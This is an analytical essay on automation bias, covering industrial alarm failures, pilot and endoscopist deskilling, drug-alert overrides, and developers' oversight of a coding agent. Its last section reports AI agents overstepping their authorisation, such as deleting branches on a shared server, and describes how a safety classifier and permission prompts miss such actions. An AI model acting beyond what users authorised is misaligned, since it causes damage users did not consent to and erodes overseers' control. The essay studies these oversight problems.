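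Control room operators may work through days of quiet before several things go wrong together. Nobody can watch hundreds of readings at once, so operators depend on alarms. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on a power failure in 2003, describes two types of alarm. A status alarm signals that a device such as a switch has changed state, and a limit alarm signals that a measurement has gone outside its set range. An operator who waits for alarms is therefore not necessarily complacent. It matters more what the operator does when other evidence suggests that the alarms or instruments are wrong.

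### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply that carried away its heat. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

An indicator light led the operators at Three Mile Island to believe that a valve had closed. The President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. According to BTW Media, the operators stopped the leak about two hours and 22 minutes later by closing another valve downstream. By then, part of the reactor core had been without enough cooling water for some time.

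Several readings contradicted the light. The drain pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, a sump that collected leaks was filling, radiation was rising in the reactor building and the pressure of the cooling water was falling. The operators could therefore have known that the light was wrong, but the control room made these signs harder to interpret. Many instruments were out of calibration, and a shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. Operators who work in such a room learn that a lit alarm usually needs no action.

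The operators also took eight minutes to discover that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered the indicator light for one of these valves. Nobody knows why they missed the light for the other.

Automation bias describes the mistake about the relief valve better than complacency does. The operators were busy trying to understand the plant, but they gave one indicator more weight than several readings that contradicted it. The President's Commission accepted that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had kept the emergency cooling on. It argued that "operator error" was an accurate description but did not explain the fundamental causes.

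### The 2003 blackout: silence taken for normality

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The local electricity company, FirstEnergy, had lost its alarms almost two hours earlier without its operators realising.

The alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event. New data piled up, and no more alarms reached the operators. The rest of the control system generally kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. The server running the alarm software failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the stalled software and failed too, at 14:54.

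Both failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the staff finished restarting the main server. Their diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again, and the alarms were still frozen.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines in the Cleveland area touched overgrown trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its emergency rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Meanwhile, people outside the control room kept calling with information that did not fit the silence:

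| Time | Caller | Information | FirstEnergy's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company | A shared line had disconnected and reconnected at 14:27 | Operators had seen nothing at their end |
| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at the site confirmed the event | No alarms, so no problem |
| About 15:35 | Perry nuclear plant and others | Voltage spikes and other disturbances | Probably a local fault or "somebody else's problem" |
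| 15:36 | Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the regional grid coordinator | One line would overload if another failed | Operators still did not recognise an emergency |
| 15:45 | AEP | The shared line had disconnected and stayed off | Operators recognised that it was open |

The operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong. An absence of alarms is good evidence that nothing has happened if the alarm system is working, but it is worthless if the system has failed. The operators needed to check whether the system was working, and the callers had given them a reason to do so.

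At 14:32 the better clue was that FirstEnergy's records showed no trace of the event. The line's current status would have looked normal because the line had already reconnected. The operators discussed the missing record at 14:51 and were concerned, but did not pursue it. After 15:05, operators who checked the right screen should have seen a line that was still out of service, though the screens were sometimes very slow. Paper charts in the control room had also stopped following the grid and were drawing flat lines, but there is no sign that anyone noticed.

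The operators had little reason to suspect a failure in the first 18 minutes, so it is hard to blame them for that period. By 15:19, when AEP called for the second time, insufficient checking is a much better explanation. No operator told the computer staff that something was "seriously sick" until 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm.

However, perhaps no single operator knew about all the calls. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that operators rarely shared important clues. The person responsible for voltage worked across the hall from those responsible for the lines, and each kept a separate handwritten log. The room also had no large map showing which lines were out. The operators had little emergency training, and FirstEnergy had no systematic procedure for shift-change briefings.

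MISO might have caught the problem, but its software for estimating the state of the grid was not working properly. An analyst had turned off the software's automatic schedule to fix an error, forgotten to turn it back on and gone to lunch. A second data problem then kept the software from working reliably until 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread. A minute after FirstEnergy's operator said for the second time that there was no problem, AEP decided to treat the readings from its own equipment as a "fluke".

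Had the operators recognised the problem earlier, they could have cut off customers around Cleveland and Akron. The task force's modelling indicated that cutting off enough of them before 15:41 would have prevented the loss of the Sammis-Star line, the last major failure before the blackout spread. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the body that set reliability rules for the grid, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as an adequate account of the cause and blamed decisions, actions and failures to act by people and organisations. This is fair, provided it includes the computer staff who knew about the server failures as well as the operators who did not.

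### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On 24 July 1994, an explosion hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, several hours after a thunderstorm disrupted the plant. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or about one every 2.4 seconds.

If an operator needed ten seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do, two operators working without a pause could have dealt with 132 alarms in 11 minutes. They would have missed more than half of the alarms that sounded, however conscientious they were, so the missed alarms are not evidence of complacency.

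Overload explains the earlier hours less well. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that a control valve was shut when the control system showed it as open. As at Three Mile Island, the operators had a false signal about a valve. The screens also lacked a proper overview of the process, and this would have made it harder to notice that liquid was entering part of the plant and not leaving. HSE also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A shutdown during those hours would have spared the operators from having to find the important alarm among 275.

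### Toledo: the same problem in 2022

Alarm floods, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can respond, still happen in modern control rooms. Two workers died on 20 September 2022 after an alarm flood at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes the investigation.

The refinery had been unstable all day. At 17:41 an operator at the control console opened a valve to lower the level in a drum that was filling with naphtha, a flammable liquid. The naphtha flowed into a unit that other staff had bypassed, filled a tower there and overflowed through a gas pipe into a second drum, which supplied fuel gas to the furnaces. The second drum's high-level alarm sounded at 18:10, but the console operators did not radio the workers outside until 18:17, and the console received 55 alarms in between.

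Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, released naphtha from the drum onto the ground, possibly believing it was a mixture of water and a treatment chemical. The fire at 18:46 killed them both. The valve feeding the overflow stayed open until 19:04.

The console had received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours. The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow in the gas pipe carrying the naphtha, and at 18:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. It could have helped the operators find the source of the liquid, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The drum's high-level alarm had a special colour to mark its high priority, but the operators did not respond quickly to that alarm either.

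Overload convincingly explains the delay, but a quicker radio call might not have saved the brothers. Naphtha was flowing towards the drum at about 18,700 barrels a day, while the drain into a closed system could remove only about 9,800. Someone had to realise that the valve opened at 17:41 was the source, and close it. A similar overflow had happened in 2019, but the refinery had not effectively told its console operators about it. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to think, but they would still have lacked important knowledge of that earlier overflow.

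### Checking the signals themselves

In these accidents, operators trusted a false signal, took the absence of a signal to mean that nothing was wrong, or missed a true signal among many others. Telling operators to pay more attention would do little to prevent the third failure. To catch a false signal, they need an independent reading, like the one the *Royal Majesty*'s officers could have taken from Loran-C.

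After Three Mile Island, US regulators required nuclear plants to have a direct indication of whether such relief valves were open or closed. This keeps operators from mistaking a command to the valve for its result, but a position sensor can also fail. At Toledo, one of the instruments measuring the second drum's level stuck at about 67 per cent because it was calibrated for a denser liquid, while two others showed that the liquid had reached the top of their measuring range. Comparing instruments is therefore still worthwhile after designers have improved each one.

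A missing signal is harder to notice because there is nothing to look at. The remedy is a separate alarm that sounds when the alarm system fails. For example, the alarm software can send regular messages to another device, which sounds if the messages stop. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force noted that alarm systems could give such a warning and that FirstEnergy's did not. NERC's standards have since required grid operators to have this kind of monitoring.

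It is safer to monitor an alarm system by sending a test event through the whole system and confirming that an alarm reaches the operator's screen. A monitor that checked only the server would have missed the failure at FirstEnergy, where the server appeared to be working after the restart while the alarm software was still frozen.

Such monitoring becomes more important as other alarms become rarer. In January 2022 the Toledo console averaged 4.85 alarms an hour. If alarms arrived at random, about 9 per cent of half-hour periods would be silent at that rate, compared with about 61 per cent at one alarm an hour. Reducing unnecessary alarms makes a true one easier to see, but it also makes silence so common that operators are less likely to wonder whether the system has failed.

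### Target alarm rates

The chemical and oil industries now have standards for how many alarms an operator should receive, and two of the best known are ISA 18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that own and run industrial plants. A common definition of an alarm flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes. ISA 18.2 recommends that a system be in flood for less than about 1 per cent of the time, measured over at least 30 days. EEMUA 191 describes 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as "hard to cope with", and more than 100 as likely to make the operator stop using the alarm system.

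Engineers can reduce the number of alarms by removing those that need no action or suppressing those for equipment that is shut down. To stop an alarm from sounding repeatedly when a reading hovers around its limit, they can add a short delay or a "deadband", which keeps the alarm from resetting until the reading is clearly back in the normal range. Operators may also "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a while, but this can be dangerous. At Toledo, an operator shelved two high-level alarms on the tower that was overflowing.

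The Toledo accident also suggests that meeting the monthly targets may not protect operators. The console met the ISA targets in most months of 2022, and on the day before the accident it was in flood for only 0.69 per cent of the time. On the day of the accident it was in flood for 68.75 per cent of the time, with 281 alarms in one ten-minute period during the evening shift. As CSB points out, 1 per cent of a month is about seven hours, so a console could meet the target even if one operator was overwhelmed for most of a shift.

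CSB concluded that fuller use of the standard's techniques would have made the alarm flood more manageable and could have allowed the operators to prevent or stop the overflow. Based on CSB's figures, stopping repeated alarms would probably not have been enough to end the flood. The console received 765 alarms from 203 sources between 17:30 and 18:45. If each source had sounded only once, the operators would still have received about 27 alarms every ten minutes, nearly three times the threshold for a flood. To get below the threshold, engineers would also have had to suppress many of the alarms that followed from the same upset, while still showing the one that mattered.

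The refinery has since adopted the EEMUA guidance on alarm rates after an upset. According to the CSB, it now measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. This should reveal dangerous hours that a monthly average would hide. These changes do not yet show that operators miss fewer important alarms, and one accident cannot show how many floods the standards have prevented elsewhere. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar plants, or the same plant before and after it changed its alarms, during upsets of similar severity.

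### Shutting down without waiting for an operator

Some dangers develop too quickly for an overloaded operator to handle. An independent trip system has its own sensor and shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a limit, much as the hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 stopped the beam. At Toledo, by contrast, protection against an overfull drum depended partly on an operator responding to an alarm. The grid in northern Ohio also had few automatic safeguards in 2003, although some other regions had equipment that disconnected customers when the voltage fell too low.

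A trip system can protect people even if operators misunderstand the situation, as long as they do not override it. At Three Mile Island the emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut it back because they thought the reactor had too much water.

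## Records of routine use

To find out what reliable automation does to people over months and years, researchers turn to records of ordinary work.

### Ordinary airline flights

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how airline crews use automation. The group, which included regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers, studied 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 confidential reports. It also had summary data on 9,155 normal flights on which trained observers sat in the cockpit and recorded what the crew did.

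Accident investigators had judged the pilots overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter of the accidents, and too detached from the flight to take over properly in more than half. Mode selection errors played a part in 27 per cent. The group had picked accidents that involved control of the flight path, so these percentages are a poor guide to accidents in general, and a quarter of the sample is only six or seven accidents worldwide since 1996. The group also accepted the investigators' judgements as written, including any based on the circular reasoning Dekker described.

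Observers recorded crews dealing with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights. Malfunctions also occurred in over half of the major incidents, which did not become accidents, but in only 15 per cent of the accidents. The group's first finding was that pilots often compensate for such hazards and that the aviation system depends on them to do so.

The same records show that crews routinely break a rule when breaking it seldom does harm. Airlines tell crews to go around if the aircraft's speed, descent or configuration is outside set limits late in the approach. Of the approaches that broke these limits, 97 per cent still ended in a landing, and nearly all of those landings were normal in every respect. Almost all of the 3 per cent of crews who went around exceeded some other limit while doing so. The Asiana crew who carried on below 500 feet at San Francisco therefore did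 what most crews do in that position, which the accident report alone could not have shown.

Many airlines had responded to mode confusion by having pilots call out each mode change, but crews who made every callout correctly still became confused. Observers saw that the crews who avoided confusion had worked out beforehand what the aircraft would do in the new mode. Several airlines told the group that they had drilled pilots in reading the mode labels at the expense of watching the flight path.

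An observer in the cockpit probably puts crews on their best behaviour, so lapses may be more common than these records suggest.

### What pilots can still do by hand

Almost everyone the group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual flying, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect data on it. Some pilots said they lacked confidence in their own flying and preferred to leave the automation on, which gave them even less practice.

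For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Eleven at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two also turned off the flight director. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

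The pilots had kept their skill at handling the controls fairly well. When they flew arrivals without the autopilot or flight director, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They missed 10 per cent of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, compared with 2 per cent on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

The pilots found it much harder to keep track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, seven of the 16 misplaced the point for abandoning the approach by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to use the equipment. Their worst mistakes came from not going back to the chart to check their position and the next step, which the flight computer normally tracks for them.

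Casner and his colleagues then made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. When one altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised puzzling indications in their airline's training did no better. Unlike the C-130 crew of the 1970s, who had not looked at their altimeters, these pilots noticed a problem but often failed to follow it up.

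The researchers tested each pilot once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. The co-pilot in the simulator also had instructions not to help, whereas a real one might have caught some of the errors. The best evidence that disuse caused the errors is that pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had lost the habit of following the flight because they had stopped doing so when the computer was navigating. But mind-wandering during the session could also have caused the errors directly.

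If Casner and colleagues are right, Bainbridge's prediction of skill loss applies mainly to the thinking part of the job. Hand-flying practice alone would not restore those thinking skills, especially if the flight director still shows the pilot where to steer. The ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, has since warned that systems that calculate and present information may also erode skills and engagement. In November 2022 the FAA published guidance on flight-path management that covers manual flying and monitoring and encourages airlines to give pilots chances to practise. The guidance is advisory, and its publication does not show that pilots' skills have improved.

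### A safer industry

Flying became far safer as these worries grew. The statistician Arnold Barnett and his colleague Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger boarding an airliner faced about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed in 1968–77, and about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

Automation accounts for some of the fall in accidents. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group credited automated systems with significant safety improvements, and noted that terrain warnings had greatly reduced the number of crews who flew a sound aircraft into the ground. But training, procedures and the collection of safety data improved in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to automation. Still, the fall shows that complacency has not cancelled the benefits of everything else.

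The fall in accidents also makes complacency look like a growing problem even if it is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 100 accidents in a decade and overreliance on automation contributes to 10. If better equipment reduces the other 90 to 20 in the next decade, overreliance still contributes to 10 accidents, but its share rises from a tenth to a third.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

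The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The 19 endoscopists had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

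The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

A laboratory experiment lasting one afternoon could not have detected a change that took weeks of ordinary work to develop, but the researchers could not control what else changed in the clinics. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead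 to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

The results with AI give another reason for doubt. On days when the tool was on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. If the tool helped and only their unaided skill had changed, the rate should have risen. Tiredness or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection on all days, or the doctors may have become less careful on all days and the tool made up for only part of this. The time they spent examining each bowel would help to decide between these explanations, but the centres had not recorded it.

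### Later studies of the same question

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Its rates are the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

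| Endoscopists | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the later rate runs from about 23 to 31 per cent, so a moderate loss remains possible. The less experienced doctors had nearly a year and a half of extra practice between the first and last stages, which could have hidden a loss.

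The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once doctors stop using AI. That would make it a habit of searching less, which is easier to reverse than a lost skill. The effect would still matter to patients seen on days when the AI was off.

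Other evidence is limited. Okumura and colleagues, as discussed by Pedersen and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection over three years of AI use, although doctors may naturally improve over such a long period. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but they followed only six endoscopists. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

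Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang drew together work on colonoscopy, radiology and pathology in *The Deskilling Effect* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, June 2026). They argue that the important question is what happens when the AI is unavailable, and recommend that hospitals regularly test clinicians with the AI off. This is sensible even if the Polish result turns out to be wrong, because a hospital that never runs such tests will not know whether its doctors could manage without the AI. The tests would not, however, show whether doctors can catch the AI's mistakes when it is on.

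Longer use of automation may erode skills more. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. The accountants had relied on an automated system for more than a decade, and when they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it again. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. The American College of Physicians is concerned about cases where the old skill is still needed. It treats deskilling as an ethical issue because patients come to harm when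 a system errs and the doctor can no longer catch the error, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026).

### Better results with AI overall

AI also raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points in a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues. They suspect that this figure overstates the benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups may have been performing worse than they did before they were exposed to AI. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* adds that doctors using AI also remove 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, which may add cost and anxiety without preventing cancer. Nobody yet knows how much the extra detections reduce deaths.

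The evidence from breast screening is stronger. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk, aided by the AI's marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, with about 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group. The rate of cancers discovered between screenings was no higher in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), so the radiologists did not miss more cancers while detecting more at screening.

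This seems hard to square with the experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which radiologists' detection of cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71 to 39 per cent. But MASAI measured the result over all women, and Taib's experiment isolated the cases where the machine was wrong. If the AI misses a proportion *m* of cancers, then:

change in share of cancers found = (1 − *m*) × gain on cancers the AI marks − *m* × loss on cancers it misses

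Suppose that the AI misses 10 per cent of cancers and that its marks raise radiologists' detection of the others by 10 percentage points. Out of 1,000 cancers, radiologists would find 90 more of the 900 that the AI marks and, using Taib's figures, 32 fewer of the 100 that it misses, a net gain of 58. With these numbers, the AI increases the total number of cancers found as long as it misses fewer than about 24 per cent of them.

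Now suppose that a better AI misses only 2 per cent of cancers, and that radiologists trust it so much that they find none of the ones it misses. They gain 98 detections and lose about 14, so the programme still finds many more cancers than it would without AI. If a faulty update then makes the AI miss 30 per cent and the radiologists carry on as before, they gain 70 and lose 213, which is worse than having no AI. A good overall record is therefore a sound reason to use a machine but poor evidence that its operators would notice if it got worse.

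### Alerts that doctors override

Routine records also show operators relying too little on automation. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

Many of these overrides are correct. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors treating outpatients had overridden 53 per cent of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half to be appropriate. The proportion was 92 per cent for allergy alerts but only 12 per cent for alerts about patients with poor kidney function, so the doctors were also dismissing important warnings.

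False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. If 20 prescriptions in 10,000 are dangerous, software that flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones will raise 18 true alerts and 998 false ones. A doctor who overrides every alert is right 98 per cent of the time. Usually nothing bad follows, so each override makes the next one easier, and after a few hundred the doctor may close the alert without reading it. Operators of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine learned in much the same way to press P to continue treatment after an error message.

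When this software gives no alert, however, only about 1 prescription in 4,500 is dangerous. A doctor who learns from experience will therefore ignore its alerts and assume that prescriptions without one are safe. Both habits are reasonable, but they lead the doctor to dismiss true warnings and to make omission errors when the software fails to flag a dangerous prescription.

Reducing the number of alerts can protect more patients. Suppose the designers raise the threshold so that the software flags 16 of the 20 dangerous prescriptions and only 100 safe ones, which makes about one alert in seven true. If doctors heeded a third of the true alerts before the change and heed half of them afterwards, they stop eight dangerous prescriptions instead of six, although the software detects fewer. If they still heeded only a third, they would stop fewer than before, so a hospital needs to measure doctors'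 responses as well as the number of alerts.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) looked for this kind of learning in the records of primary care clinicians. Clinicians were less likely to accept a reminder the more reminders they received, and even less likely when many were repeats for the same patient. The researchers found no sign that a heavy workload itself lowered acceptance, or that clinicians responded less to a newly introduced alert over time. Clinicians who receive many reminders may also have patients whose problems are harder to fix, and the records cannot fully separate this effect from fatigue. Still, the pattern suggests reducing repeats first, since a doctor who has already considered a warning about a patient learns nothing from seeing it again.

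## Software developers supervising AI agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results until it finishes or needs an answer. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction led to about ten actions on average. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

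A developer can check the agent's work at two main points. Before a risky action, the agent may show a permission prompt asking the developer to approve or refuse it. After the agent has finished, the developer can read and test the code. The prompts matter because a later review cannot undo some damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused parallel versions of the code. The agent set about deleting branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

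### One dangerous command

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with a classifier for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The classifier is a second AI model that judges risky actions and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user has not authorised. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out the evidence for the change.

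The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor to work on a coding project in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

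| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. They refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Adding a second pilot also made little difference in the automation bias experiments.

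Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout. Repetition probably made the testers less careful, as it does doctors who see the same alert repeatedly. People who click quickly may also get through more prompts, which could account for part of the fall. But fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the approvals, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the command even early on. They may have already had a habit of approving, failed to recognise the danger, or thought it didn't matter.

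The last possibility deserves some weight, because the project did not belong to the testers, they had nothing to lose, and they could reasonably assume that the vendor had made the test environment safe. Pilots in a simulator are not in danger either, but they are practising for a job in which they will be. The artificial setting also made the comparison with the classifier unfair, because it could weaken motivation, which affects only the testers' performance. The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is therefore probably wider than it would be among developers protecting their own work. However, the test command was clearly dangerous, and real ones are often harder to judge.

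Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product. It had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, and the classifier missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The company wrote then that the classifier was arguably a step back for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let through 11 per cent of the commands.

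Evidence from real projects is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. These users had their own work at stake, but they had chosen which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

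### What a 97 per cent approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent reported in Anthropic's earlier posts. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone is very weak evidence for it, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too.

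Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 prompts are for dangerous commands, and that users refuse another 290 because they want something done differently. Users would approve 97.0 per cent of the prompts if they caught all ten dangerous commands and 97.1 per cent if they caught none. The approval rate therefore wouldn't show whether they were protecting their systems. The same was true of doctors' override rates for drug alerts. The experiment with the testers is more informative because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous.

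The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. They are evidently willing to disagree with the agent, so general deference does not explain the 97 per cent very well. A plan comes up once per task and describes in ordinary language what the agent is going to do, so users can easily see whether it matches what they want. A permission prompt may show a line of code in the middle of other work, and the question is usually trivial. This difference fits both the attention model and the idea that people skip checks to save effort.

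However, rejecting a plan is often a way of asking for something different. Plans may also need changing far more often than commands, in which case a careful user would reject more of them. The 39 per cent is therefore good evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

Many users no longer receive most permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

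A classifier could make the remaining prompts more worth reading. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would stop about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who judged only those 48 would find that one in six was dangerous, instead of one in a thousand. But Claude Code usually tries another approach after a block, and returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This reduces interruptions but gives developers few chances to learn what the classifier gets wrong.

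### Defects that pass the tests

Permission prompts do little to stop an agent from writing code that runs safely but does the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers notice such mistakes. Each of the 36 participants used an agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic tests in two, and in the other two contained a silent defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

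In one task, the program had to calculate what a member owed, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find the error by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the total was not zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results. They had rarely neglected to check:

| How far the participant got | Number of the 71 tasks |
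|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, the participant had never produced evidence that would reveal it. Many had rerun the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, the participant had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant, much like the Berlin students who looked at readings without taking them in.

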